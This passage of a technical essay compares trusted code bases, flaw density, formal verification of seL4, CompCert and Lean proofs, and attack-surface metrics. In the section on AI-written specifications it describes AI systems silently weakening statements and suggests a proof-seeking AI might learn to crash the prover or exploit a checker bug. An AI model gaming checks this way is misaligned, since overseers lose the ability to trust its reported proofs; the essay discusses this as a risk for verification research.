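That is close to what the flaw-density model predicts. If every line is equally likely to be wrong, big files have more flaws only because they have more lines, and choosing them saves no reading at all. Line counts therefore seem to be a reasonable first estimate of how many flaws a system has, but almost no help in finding them. Models based on how often files had changed and who had worked on them did better, saving 16–42% of the reading in Firefox and over 28% in Linux. (Both studies include only known flaws, and people may simply search harder in large, busy files.)

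Lines differ in risk for other reasons too. In *Predicting Vulnerable Software Components*, Neuhaus, Zimmermann and colleagues (2007) found that Mozilla components were likely to be vulnerable if they imported or called the same things as other vulnerable components. Risk therefore depends on what code does as well as on its length. *Static Security Vulnerability Scanning of Proprietary and Open-Source Software* (2025) reports one scanner alert per 257 lines in one part of a company's code and one per 2,825 in another, although similar teams had written them. Alerts are not confirmed flaws, but if flaw density varied as much, a system could have as many flaws as one eleven times its size. The people who write the code also matter. In *Security Incentivization* (2026), teams with a financial incentive to write secure code had fewer security issues per line than teams without one, though the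 difference between user-facing code and server code was larger.

Comparing whole operating systems is harder. Heiser counts about ten critical exploits a year for Linux, and says the commercial microkernel systems QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx have also had critical vulnerabilities. But far more people look for flaws in Linux, so these counts don't measure the systems' relative risk.

### Removing code or removing trust

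Daniel J. Bernstein began writing qmail, an email delivery program, in 1995 as a secure alternative to Sendmail. He reviews what worked in *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0* (2007). In his slides, he repeats his original complaint that Sendmail's design made any minor bug in its 41,000 lines a major security risk. The problem was more that all of those lines were trusted than that there were so many. qmail grew about eightfold between its first version and version 1.0, from 14,903 words of code to 117,685.

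In March 1997 Bernstein offered $500 to the first person to publish a verifiable security hole in qmail. ITWriting's *How to write secure (and less buggy) code* quotes his 2007 statement that nobody had found one, in which he raised the offer to $1,000. The article says that he credits this record to minimising trusted code and considers least privilege ineffective. Least privilege, one of the main ideas behind microkernels, means giving each component only the permissions it needs. For the 43 vulnerabilities in the fourth row of the table, it would keep the attacker from taking over the whole machine, but the application would still rely on the component that the attacker controls, so these cases are no improvement if removing trust is all that matters.

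qmail is weaker evidence for small trusted bases than this suggests. The abstract of Bernstein's paper says that qmail fails to meet the standards for partitioning that the paper sets out, and that other engineering allowed it to survive. LWN's *Daniel Bernstein* (2007) quotes his admission that some of its security mechanisms were "half-baked ideas" that achieved nothing. A 2018 commentary with the same title as the paper suspects that the real secret was his years of identifying error-prone programming habits and redesigning his tools to avoid them. The two explanations are compatible, since Bernstein points out that expensive ways of eliminating bugs are affordable when there is little trusted code to apply them to. But one very careful programmer can't show how much of the credit belongs to size. Bortzmeyer (2010), in *Quelques pensées de Bernstein sur la sécurité*, also objects that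 Bernstein compares qmail only with Sendmail and ignores newer rivals such as Postfix and Exim.

### Enclaves, where trust moved into the chip

A hardware enclave is an area of memory that the processor encrypts and isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. Like Flicker, it lets sensitive code run on a computer whose other software might be malicious. Cloud companies sell enclaves to customers who want to use the companies' computers without trusting the companies. The software inside an enclave can be very small.

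Unmitigated Risk's *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* argues that enclaves can't deliver this. Many enclaves share parts of the processor with other customers' programs, and researchers have found many side-channel attacks, which deduce secrets from indirect effects such as timing. The cloud company also has physical access to the machine, which the TEE.Fail attack relies on. McCune and colleagues explicitly excluded sophisticated hardware attacks from Flicker's guarantees. This exclusion leaves out the main threat for a customer who wants protection from the machine's owner.

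Attacks like these don't need a flaw in the enclave's own code, so counting its lines doesn't show whether the enclave is secure against them. The designers removed the operating system from the TCB but made the customer depend more on the chip and on whoever has possession of it.

The author still values enclaves for proving narrow facts, such as which program issued a certificate, and is building a service on enclaves with dedicated processors and memory, which reduces the side-channel problem. The author also thinks that similar technology works well in a security key that users carry with them. The two cases differ in who holds the hardware, which code size does not measure.

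### What happened to the Orange Book

The Orange Book is the largest attempt so far to make industry build systems around a trusted base and have someone else grade them. The US government did not charge for evaluations, but vendors had to spend time on them and produce paperwork. Schaefer, who was chief scientist of the centre that ran the programme, recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that evaluators soon ran into ambiguous wording in the criteria, and that the people who had written it disagreed about what it meant. Each ruling took weeks, months or years. Rulings set precedents for later evaluations and always seemed to add requirements, which became known as "criteria creep". Some evaluations took so long that the hardware became obsolete and the vendor gave up.

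The yearly figures in Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) add up to 76 completed evaluations between 1984 and 1998, some of them for new versions of the same product. Only nine were in B3 or A1, the two classes that required developers to minimise the TCB. There was little demand for such systems. In a trial with military email, a system that enforced the Bell–LaPadula rules proved almost unusable, and commercial customers did not want these controls. In 1990, Digital Equipment cancelled the last high-security evaluation of a major vendor's product because the market was too small. According to Schaefer, even the centre's director and most of its office chiefs could not be persuaded to use the approved products. An international scheme, the Common Criteria, replaced the Orange Book in 1999.

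The most damaging finding came in the late 1990s, when independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial products. Lipner writes that evaluated products "fared no better under attack than any others". In 2014 the American successor to the programme concluded that evaluating whole operating systems did not improve security enough to justify the cost. But 61 of the 76 evaluations were in classes C1, C2 or B1, which did not require a small TCB. Their record suggests that documenting and checking the features of a large system does little to stop attackers. It provides almost no evidence about small systems, because so few were evaluated.

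The programme also shows how ranking systems can go wrong. KVM/370, which had a security kernel, satisfied the A1 requirements for architecture and formal verification. Schaefer says it would still have received a D, the lowest grade, because the kernel couldn't distinguish individual users within each virtual machine. Many buyers demanded A1 where B1 would have been enough, and at least one asked for A2, a class that existed only in drafts.

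Lipner, who later led Microsoft's programme for secure software development, thinks the harm probably outweighed the good. Schaefer is more sympathetic to the original aims, and complains that the products that won in the market have kernels with millions of lines of privileged code.

### Does AI make small bases more valuable?

Attackers no longer need much skill. *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that most AI systems, not only the most advanced, can carry out cyberattacks automatically. In a working draft on security policy, ekr (2026) writes that AI models are very effective at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and judges that attackers currently have the advantage. Security engineer Dino Dai Zovi, quoted in Unmitigated Risk, argues that if AI makes this work 10–100 times easier, unnecessary attack surface becomes 10–100 times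 more of a liability. He advises making the reduction of attack surfaces and TCBs the priority.

The flaw-density model gives a way to check this. It put the expected number of flaws at 5 for a small microkernel and 13,000 for Linux. Suppose attackers have the same chance of finding each flaw within a year, and AI multiplies that chance first by 10 and then by 100:

| Chance of finding a given flaw | Expected finds, Linux | Expected finds, microkernel | Chance of at least one, microkernel |
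|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 130 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 10% | 1,300 | 0.5 | 39% |

Dai Zovi is right that each extra line adds more risk as searching gets easier. The microkernel is far safer than Linux at every level, but its chance of a break-in rises from close to zero to nearly 40%, whereas attackers could find a way into Linux all along. As attackers improve, small size alone therefore protects a system less, and removing the last few flaws matters more.

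Small size also helps defenders, who can search for flaws too. If they found and fixed nine in ten flaws in both systems before the attackers started, the microkernel's 39% would fall to about 5%, while attackers could still expect to find 130 flaws in Linux. This is optimistic for both systems, since AI is likely to help defenders find the same flaws it would have helped attackers find. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* cites Mythos, an Anthropic model, and Glasswing, the project that gave selected organisations access to it, as evidence that AI can help defenders find and fix hidden flaws. It adds that this changes little for organisations that can't handle the findings and release fixes. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* predicts that attackers will concentrate on old software whose flaws defenders can find but not reliably patch.

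Code that people have carefully reviewed can still contain flaws for AI to find. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) describes Ozment and Schechter's study of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for auditing their code. Over 7.5 years and 15 releases, people reported fewer and fewer of the original flaws, but the median vulnerability survived for at least 2.6 years. New code also kept adding flaws. Defenders have the best chance of removing the flaws from a trusted base that is small and hardly changes. The L4 kernels, which have grown very little, come close to that.

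## What must still be trusted after software has been proved correct?

Users of proved code must still trust the hardware, some unproved code, the program that checked the proof, and the specification. A proof rules out even flaws that no reviewer or AI system has thought to look for, but only if its assumptions are true. Reviewers can therefore check a list of assumptions instead of a large amount of code. This makes formal verification the closest precedent in computer security for judging alignment methods by what they assume.

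### The assumptions behind seL4

The main proof for the seL4 microkernel shows that the kernel's C code does what the specification requires for every possible input. The original proof had about 24 lines for every line of C, and Heiser says that the proofs have since grown from 200,000 lines to well over a million. Nobody has to trust those lines, because a program checks them. Further proofs show that the kernel, as specified, can enforce confidentiality, integrity and availability, and these results also hold for the C code because it matches the specification.

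The first proof of the seL4 kernel (Klein 2009) depended on the compiler, the assembly code (instructions written directly for the processor), the boot code that starts the kernel, the management of the processor's caches, and the hardware. The compiler was by far the largest piece of software among these. seL4's developers use GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines and, in Heiser's view, probably has bugs. The C language is also ambiguous in places, so even a compiler without bugs could give a line a different meaning from the one used in the proof.

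The developers solved this by checking the compiler's output with separate tools, which prove that the compiled binary means the same as the C code does in the main proof. If GCC mistranslates the kernel, this check fails, so the compiler is no longer in the TCB, although nobody has proved anything about GCC in general.

On processors that support the binary check, seven assumptions remain, according to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*:

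- The assembly code, about 340 lines on ARM processors, is correct.
- The hardware works to its specification, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The kernel manages caches and similar hardware features correctly.
- The boot code, about 1,200 lines, puts the kernel into the right initial state.
- Memory behaves in a standard way while the kernel is running.
- Devices that can write directly to memory do not overwrite the kernel.
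- The model of the hardware includes every channel through which secrets could leak. (Only the confidentiality proof needs this.)

The developers know that the last assumption is false, because the model leaves out timing, so a program may still learn a secret from how long something takes. They separately list two assumptions about the proof itself, that its logic is consistent and that the prover checked it correctly.

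The list has grown from five items to seven, even though the largest piece of software is no longer on it. It grew partly because the newer list is more detailed and partly because it covers the confidentiality proof. Users have to trust less than they did in 2009, but someone who only counted the assumptions would conclude the opposite.

The items also differ greatly in size. The seL4 developers call the remaining pieces "small, specific, and easy to understand", which is fair for 340 lines of assembly code but not for a modern processor. In an attack called Rowhammer, for example, a program reads the same memory so often that neighbouring bits change, and no proof about the kernel's code prevents this. The assumption about devices also brings some drivers back into the TCB after the microkernel design had moved them out. A faulty driver could tell its device to overwrite the kernel, so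 the driver needs its own proof unless the hardware limits which memory the device can reach.

For most of the C code, the prover checks that the developers' list of assumptions is complete. A forum post, *Which code is verified?*, explains that every C function in the kernel's source file must have a proof, be covered by an explicit assumption, or never be called by the kernel, and that the proof fails otherwise. The prover can't do this for the assumption about memory. The developers had to work out for themselves which conditions were needed there, and they ask readers to trust that they found them all.

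The specification could also be wrong. Heiser points out that nobody can prove that a specification has every property people expect of it, because those expectations are informal. The proofs of confidentiality, integrity and availability reduce this risk by showing that the specification has those three properties.

### Is a proved kernel still in the TCB?

If the TCB is everything whose failure could break a security property, a kernel that has been proved correct is still part of it. The kernel still decides every access, and if a faulty chip makes it fail, the security property fails too. Heiser writes that verification "takes the kernel out of the TCB", because you only have to trust mathematics, "besides the proof assumptions and the underlying hardware". Taken literally, this is wrong under that definition. People still rely on the kernel, but the proof makes it trustworthy by giving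 them a very good reason to do so.

The compiler is outside the TCB because the check on the binary would catch a mistranslation, even if an attacker had written the compiler. The programmers who wrote the proved C code are also outside it, since a mistake by any of them would have made the proof fail.

Heiser's qualification also covers part of the kernel itself, about 1,540 lines of assembly and boot code. At 0.5 flaws per thousand lines, the rate that Biggs and colleagues used, that code would have a 46% chance of containing no flaws, compared with under 1% for a whole kernel of 10,000 lines. The real chance could be higher, because the developers have reviewed this code thoroughly by hand, or lower, because low-level code is easy to get wrong.

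The proofs also apply only to certain versions of seL4. They cover a kernel running on a single processor core, and Heiser expects the version for systems that mix critical and less critical tasks to be proved in 2027. June Andronick, one of the researchers behind the proofs, is more careful than Heiser. In her slides, *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, she warns that inappropriate claims could have serious consequences in real systems.

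Researchers in formal verification often use "TCB" for whatever a proof depends on, and Heiser's sentence makes sense in that usage. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) use the term this way in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, where they look for flaws in a TCB that includes the specification, the verification tools, the operating system and the hardware.

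### Where verified systems failed

A distributed system runs on several computers that must stay consistent even when some crash or messages get lost. The protocols for this are known to be hard to implement. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months examining IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems whose developers had proved their protocols correct, and found 16 flaws. They read the code and specifications, wrote test cases, and used a tool that duplicated network packets, interrupted disk writes and simulated other faults.

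| Location | Flaws | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A client could hide extra commands inside one request |
| Specification | 2 | A server that executed duplicate requests could pass verification |
| Verification tools | 3 | A crash of the prover counted as a successful proof |
| Proved protocols | 0 | |

Most of these flaws are ordinary. Chapar's proof depended on a reliable network, but its developers sent messages by UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. This false assumption caused two of the flaws. Lost packets could leave a server with old data indefinitely, and duplicated packets could make it overwrite new data with old.

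One of the 11 flaws in the first row is harder to classify. Verdi crashed in code that Coq, a proof assistant, had generated from a proved function. The function used more memory the further one computer fell behind the others, and ran out when the gap exceeded 500,000 requests. The function was correct, but the proof didn't cover its memory use.

Fonseca and colleagues tested the flaw in IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines of the server so that it no longer filtered out duplicate requests, and the altered server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they already knew about this and that their definition of correctness did not require the filter. Whether or not this is a flaw, a user who expected the proof to cover duplicates would have been wrong.

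For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues looked at a year of bug reports for four widely used, unverified distributed systems. All four had protocol flaws, which accounted for 12 of the 555 reports. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. But finding no protocol flaws in the verified systems after months of searching is good evidence that the proofs worked.

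The flaws were in connecting code, specifications and tools that typically total a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of what the proofs depended on, so the size of the TCB would have been a poor guide to where to look. Still, Fonseca and colleagues left the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifier out of their study, so the results don't show that those parts were sound. IronFleet, which had the least unproved code of the three systems, was the only one with no flaws in its connecting code.

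The evidence from CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that it translates programs correctly, is similar. In 2011 Yang and colleagues tested compilers on randomly generated C programs, looking for crashes and for programs whose behaviour depended on the compiler. According to Fonseca and colleagues, they found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 11 bugs in CompCert. An equal share would have been about 30, though bug counts also depend on how hard people look. The location of the bugs is more informative than the count. kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, recalls that the verified optimisation passes had no bugs, while the front end, which no proof covered at the time, had some.

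kirancodes ran a similar test in 2026 on lean-zip, a program for compressing files that ten AI agents had written and proved correct. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data under one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data. (Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy this theorem too, so it means little without lean-zip's other theorems about the compressed format.) kirancodes removed the theorems and documentation, so as not to reveal that the code was verified, and had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, attack it. Over about 19 hours, Claude ran the program more than 105 million times on generated inputs.

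The search found no memory errors in the application code but two flaws elsewhere. A 156-byte archive with a declared size of several exabytes could crash the program, because the proofs did not cover the code that reads archive headers. The other flaw was in the runtime of Lean, the language in which the agents had written both the program and its proofs. To make room for an array, the runtime added a small number to the requested size. If the request was close to the largest number the computer can represent, the sum wrapped round to a small number, so the runtime allocated too little memory and the program wrote far past the end of it. Every Lean program that allocates arrays of this kind depends on the faulty function, so this one flaw could undermine many proved programs at once.

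### Proof checkers and the list of axioms

People can use proofs from sources they don't trust because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. In Lean, a proof is an expression in a formal language, and a relatively small program called the kernel (unrelated to an operating-system kernel) checks that each step follows from Lean's rules. The rest of Lean, including its tools for finding proofs, only proposes expressions for the kernel to check. If one of those tools or a language model produces a faulty proof, the kernel should reject it.

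Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) announced a complete computer-checked proof that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Claude worked for 11 days, largely on its own, and wrote 13 million lines of Lean with 29,500 intermediate theorems. No human could reasonably read all of this, but a reader who trusts the kernel only has to check that the one-line final statement is Fermat's.

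The reader also has to know which axioms the proof uses, because anyone could prove the theorem in one step by adding it as an axiom. Lean has a command for this, `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. Most ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three:

- Two statements that each imply the other are equal.
- If two objects are related by a given relation, they become equal when one groups objects by that relation.
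- One can choose an element from any collection that is not empty.

If a writer leaves a gap in the proof and marks it with "sorry", the list of axioms includes an extra one for that gap. The list gives a literal count of assumptions, which is useful because anyone can produce it in seconds and it reveals hidden gaps.

Lean's list of axioms leaves out much of what a proof depends on. It omits the kernel, the hardware the kernel runs on, and Lean's runtime, where kirancodes found the faulty function. It also omits definitions, so a proof about a program may depend on a mistaken description of the processor without the list showing it. The conditions inside the theorem are missing too. A researcher studying debate between AI systems could write "the judge is correct" as an axiom, and Lean would list it. If the researcher made it a condition of the theorem instead, the list would be one item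 shorter, but the result would depend on the judge just as much. Ranking theorems by their number of axioms would reward this change, although the argument would be no better.

### When AI writes the statement too

The one-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to check, but software specifications are usually much longer, and AI systems increasingly write them too. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe several studies of what can go wrong. Their company sells verification services, so they stand to gain if expert review is needed, but other people conducted the studies.

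In one test from the benchmark FaithformBench, researchers gave an AI system a deliberately false step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 45.) The system translated this into Lean but restricted x to natural numbers, which the original did not. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible condition, so Lean would accept a proof of the false step. The researchers found silent changes of this kind in every specially trained translation system they tested, and the systems that were best at translating correct statements made them most often.

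In another study, 89.5% of an AI agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics compiled in Lean, but the agent produced a faithful translation only 60.5% of the time. Formal models of real software can also be unfaithful. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how the database etcd keeps its copies consistent, it returned a model close to the textbook protocol, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code.

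Tolmach and Klaus point out that an AI system rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it is supposed to prove. This is Coral's point about strong searches finding things the designer never imagined. IronFleet's tools had a flaw that made them count a crash as a success. That flaw would rarely matter to a person who wants a real proof, but a system that searches for anything the checker accepts might learn to crash the prover.

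The checker's core, called the kernel, could also have a flaw. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) reports that people discussing new Lean proofs now worry that a language model may have exploited a kernel bug, but he gives no case where this has happened. According to Keles, a tool called comparator is becoming the standard way to validate new Lean proofs. It checks that a submitted proof establishes exactly the statement that somebody else set and uses only the permitted axioms. This protects against a weakened statement, as long as the original statement was right.

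*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar safeguard. Researchers at Google and Google DeepMind had AI agents prove security properties of the code that the messaging app Signal uses for encryption. A person guides one agent in writing the specification. Other agents then write the proofs without supervision, and the system accepts a proof only if it passes the Lean kernel's check against the approved specification. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and descriptions of the processor, or about 250 lines of proof for every trusted line. But the trusted part is still more than twice as long as the seL4 kernel, and somebody has to make sure that it is right.

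### Proofs for 123 libraries

The widest use of AI-written proofs so far covers 123 open-source software libraries. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal-methods company, to have Claude prove security properties of the libraries' compiled code. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, gives the number of lines as 180 million, while Keles writes of a billion.

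The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each test enters a library at a particular point. For 239 of these entry points, Claude proved that the test program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into their code). The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of testing could cover them all. The kernel of Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, checked the proofs.

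EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks and that Claude also patched bugs it found. seL4's first proof took 11 person-years. But the seL4 proof covers everything the kernel's specification requires, while the new proofs mainly establish that programs don't crash. An image library could show the wrong picture every time and still satisfy such a proof, unless the test program included an assertion about the picture.

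Using existing tests was a sensible way to avoid the problem of weakened statements. People had already decided what each test should check, so Claude didn't have to invent a specification. But the proofs cover only what those people thought to test. Code may still crash when an application reaches it some other way.

The proofs also depend on a simplified model of the computer. They apply to programs that run a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory, on a model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Anthropic and Theorem proved properties of the compiled programs, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Keles still considers the trusted part huge, because the models of the processor and Linux both need checking. Most phones and personal computers use ARM or x86 processors. Their compiled versions of these libraries are different programs, and a compiler bug could introduce a flaw there that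 the RISC-V version doesn't have.

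## How is an attack surface counted?

Engineers count an attack surface by listing the ways data can get into or out of a system, weighting each by how useful it would be to an attacker, and adding up the weights. The total depends on how much of the system outsiders can reach, so an administrator can shrink it by turning off a feature, without deleting any code. The size of a TCB depends instead on how much code has to work correctly.

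### Howard's list for Windows

Howard's *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface* (2003) describes the problem that led to the first count of an attack surface. His group at Microsoft was helping product teams improve security, and the question came up of how much more secure a product's next version was than the one on sale. He asked many security academics, and none knew how to even define the answer.

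Howard counted the features that an attacker might try rather than known flaws, because the next attack may use a flaw that nobody has found yet. He compares these features to banks, which will always attract attacks, whether or not they have a weakness to exploit.

*Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, by Howard, Pincus and Wing, gives an example that shows why flaws and the routes to them should be counted separately. In February 2002 Microsoft fixed a flaw in the component that Windows used to display web pages. The component did not check the length of objects embedded in a page, so an object longer than 512 bytes could run as a program with the user's permissions. The browser and the mail program both used this component, so an attacker could reach the same flaw by two routes, a web page or an email. Both routes needed a setting that let pages run ActiveX controls, which are small downloadable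 programs. Users who had turned that setting off were safe from both attacks, even if they didn't know the flaw existed.

Howard's group made its list by going through old Windows vulnerabilities and working out which feature each attack had used. This gave 17 "attack vectors". They included open sockets, where a program listens for data from the network, and services, which are programs that run in the background. His co-authors later noticed that the list left out scripting, which lets a web page or email run code, and added three more. Howard and colleagues published these weights for the 20 vectors:

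| Feature | Weight of each instance |
|---|---|
| Open socket | 1.0 |
| Endpoint for remote procedure calls | 0.9 |
| Named pipe | 0.8 |
| Anonymous connections to pipes and shared folders | 0.9 |
| Service | 0.4, plus 0.8 if on by default, plus 0.9 if run as administrator |
| Web server component for a protocol | 1.0 |
| Web server filter | 1.0 |
| Dynamic web page | 0.6 |
| Account | 0.7, plus 0.9 if an administrator's, plus 0.9 if guest |
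| File that anyone can fully control | 0.7 |
| Registry key that anyone can fully control | 0.4 |
| Shared folder that anyone can fully control | 0.9 |
| Web folder that can run programs | 1.0 |
| VBScript, JScript or ActiveX | 1.0 for each of two programs that runs it |

The table has fewer than 20 rows because services, accounts and scripting (the last row) each cover three vectors. A service that starts by default and runs as administrator counts under all three service vectors, so it scores 2.1, although Howard's scale for a single vector runs from 0.1 for a low threat to 1.0 for a severe one. The weights are the judgements of people who knew Windows well. A named pipe, which programs use to exchange data, has a slightly lower weight than a socket because attackers generally can't reach it over the internet.

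Suppose a computer has ten open sockets, five services that all start by default and run as administrator, and a guest account. Its owner closes three sockets, disables three services and disables the guest account:

| Feature | Weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sockets | 1.0 | 10 × 1.0 = 10.0 | 7 × 1.0 = 7.0 |
| Services | 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.1 | 5 × 2.1 = 10.5 | 2 × 2.1 = 4.2 |
| Guest account | 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
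| Total | | 22.1 | 11.2 |

The score falls by about half, and disabling the services lowers it more than the other two changes combined. But the sum doesn't account for how the features combine. A socket adds 1.0 whether the service behind it runs as administrator or as an ordinary user, although Howard and colleagues consider the latter less attackable.

Howard's first scores for real systems were 348.9 for Windows 2000 as installed and 173.9 for Windows Server 2003. Adding a single feature, Microsoft's web server, raised the score for Windows NT 4.0 from 316.9 to 597.9. It raised the score for Server 2003 only from 173.9 to 188.8, because the web server team had since redesigned its product.

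Howard and colleagues also measured two systems before and after applying Microsoft's security checklists. The score for Windows NT 4.0 with its web server fell 34%, from 598.3 to 395.4, and the score for Windows 2000 fell 11%, from 342.2 to 305.1. Administrators following the checklists disable services, delete unnecessary accounts and tighten permissions. These steps were almost certain to lower the score, because they change the things it counts. The comparison between the two systems is more informative, since NT 4.0 scored higher after hardening than Windows 2000 did before it.

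(The starting scores differ slightly from Howard's earlier ones. The three new vectors can't explain why Windows 2000 went down, since an extra vector can only raise a score, so the set-up or the weights must have changed too.)

### Replacing the list with a definition

Howard's method requires an expert on each system. Manadhata and Wing tried it on four versions of Linux, as they describe in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (2011). The method didn't specify Linux's attack vectors, so they searched public security bulletins for features that attackers had used and sorted these into 14 classes. They also found no systematic way to choose weights, so they weighted all the classes equally. They decided to replace the list of classes with a definition that developers without much security expertise could apply to any program.

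The definition starts from the system's environment. This consists of a user, who represents the attacker, a store of data such as files, and all the other systems that this one might communicate with. The system's own code consists of methods, which are named pieces of code that other code can call. A method is a direct entry point in any of these cases:

- The user or another system calls it and passes it data.
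- It reads data from the store.
- It calls a method of another system and gets data back.

A method is an indirect entry point if it gets data from another entry point, whether direct or indirect. For example, one method of a web server might receive a user's name and password and pass them to a second method that checks them. The first is a direct entry point and the second is an indirect one. If the second passes the name to a third method, the third is also an indirect entry point.

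A direct exit point sends data to the environment, for instance by writing to a log file, and an indirect exit point passes data to another exit point. Exit points are part of the attack surface because some attacks exploit what a system sends out. For example, an attacker may put a link to an important file where a program expects its own temporary file. When the program writes to the temporary file, it overwrites the important one.

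The attacker also needs channels, such as sockets and pipes, to connect to the system. Finally, the attacker can use untrusted data items, which are persistent data, such as files, database records and cookies, that direct entry points read or direct exit points write. An attacker who can't connect to a program may still be able to change a file that the program will read later.

The attack surface is a triple of sets, (M, C, I), where M contains the entry and exit points, C the channels, and I the untrusted data items. To make this precise, Manadhata and Wing model the system and everything in its environment as automata, abstract machines that move from one state to another by performing actions. When one automaton performs an output action, every other automaton with an input action of the same name performs it at the same moment, and data passes between them. Direct entry points are input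 actions, direct exit points are output actions, and indirect points are internal actions, which other automata cannot see.

Under this definition, a method counts if outside data can reach it, even if nobody has ever attacked anything like it. The same program can have different attack surfaces in different environments, because a method that only one other system can call is an entry point only where that system is present.

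### Comparing surfaces without numbers

The first way to compare two systems uses only set inclusion. System A has a larger attack surface than system B if each of A's three sets contains everything in B's corresponding set and at least one contains something more. Set inclusion also allows a comparison of two safety arguments without weighting their assumptions.

Manadhata and Wing prove that if A has the larger surface and all else is equal, then A admits more potential attacks. They define a potential attack as any possible sequence of actions, by the system and its environment, that includes at least one of the system's input or output actions. The proof has two steps:

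1. A has all of B's methods, channels and data items, and the environment is the same. Whatever can happen with B can therefore happen with A, so every potential attack on B is also a potential attack on A.
2. A has something extra. If it is a method, then data can pass between it and the environment, directly or through other methods, so at least one possible sequence includes it. That sequence can't happen with B, which lacks the method. If the extra item is a channel, some method of A needs that channel in order to run, and the same reasoning applies to that method. The argument for data items is similar.

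The theorem requires no weights or probabilities, but its conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Under this definition, a potential attack is any exchange between the system and its environment, including a user reading her own email. Sequences can be any length, so both systems will usually have infinitely many potential attacks. "More" therefore means that A's potential attacks include all of B's and some others. The theorem doesn't show that any of the others would succeed.

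The condition that all else is equal also rules out some cases. Suppose B is a mail server and A is the same server with a new filter that rejects malformed messages before the rest of the code sees them. The filter receives data from outside, so it adds an entry point and A has the larger attack surface. But the filter also blocks sequences that were possible with B, so the first step of the proof fails. The theorem is a reason for caution about adding features, but it is not an argument against a safeguard that closes other routes.

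Manadhata and Wing extend the comparison to two systems, A and B, whose three sets are identical. If some method runs with more privileges on A than on B, or requires fewer access rights, and nothing on A is safer than on B, then A has the larger measurement and at least as many potential attacks. This comparison needs only a ranking, such as that code running as administrator can do more damage than code running as an ordinary user.

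Set inclusion works well for comparing two versions of one program, where the newer version keeps everything in the older one and adds features. It is little help for choosing between rival products, because separate teams write different methods and neither product's set is likely to include the other's.

### Damage and effort

For such cases Manadhata and Wing give every item on the attack surface a number, which is the damage an attacker could do with it divided by the effort needed to use it. They estimate both from properties that a developer can look up:

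| Item | Damage depends on | Effort depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Entry or exit point | Privileges the code runs with | Access rights needed to reach it |
| Channel | What the protocol lets through | Access rights needed to connect |
| Data item | Its type | Access rights needed to read or change it |

Privileges matter because an attacker who takes control of a method gains its powers. On Unix, the worst case is a method running as root, the account that can do anything. The type of a data item matters because, for example, a file can contain a program, unlike a Windows registry entry.

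Writing r for the ratio of damage to effort, the measurement of the attack surface is the triple

(Σ r(m), Σ r(c), Σ r(i)),

where the sums run over all entry and exit points m in M, all channels c in C and all data items i in I. Howard added everything into one total, but here the three totals stay separate.

The justification comes from risk analysis, which defines the risk from a set of events as the sum of each event's probability multiplied by its consequences. Here an event is a successful attack through one item, and the ratio represents the consequences. The probability is the chance that the code contains an exploitable flaw. Manadhata and Wing consider this too hard to estimate, so they set it to 1, which amounts to assuming that every method has such a flaw.

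They call it conservative to assume that every method has a flaw, but this pessimism doesn't affect comparisons. If every method had a 1% chance of a flaw instead, every total would be a hundredth as large and the ranking would be the same. The comparison does rely on every method having the same chance of a flaw. That is doubtful, because Neuhaus and colleagues found in Mozilla's code that the risk of a vulnerability depends on what the code does.

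Manadhata and Wing worked with the business software company SAP to apply their method to large Java systems. *Attack Surface Score for Software Systems* (Rajbhandari, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025) still uses the same ratio as the basis for a score between 0 and 1.

### Two mail servers

*An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) gives the fullest worked measurement. It measures two IMAP servers, Courier and Cyrus, which store people's email and let them read it from other computers. Golubitsky compared the attack surfaces of these two and a third, and noted that nobody had formally compared the servers' security despite their popularity. The relevant code had nearly 33,000 lines in Courier and nearly 34,000 in Cyrus, so a line count would barely distinguish them.

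The measurement had three parts:

1. The researchers searched the code for methods that call certain standard functions for reading or writing data. They counted these as direct entry and exit points.
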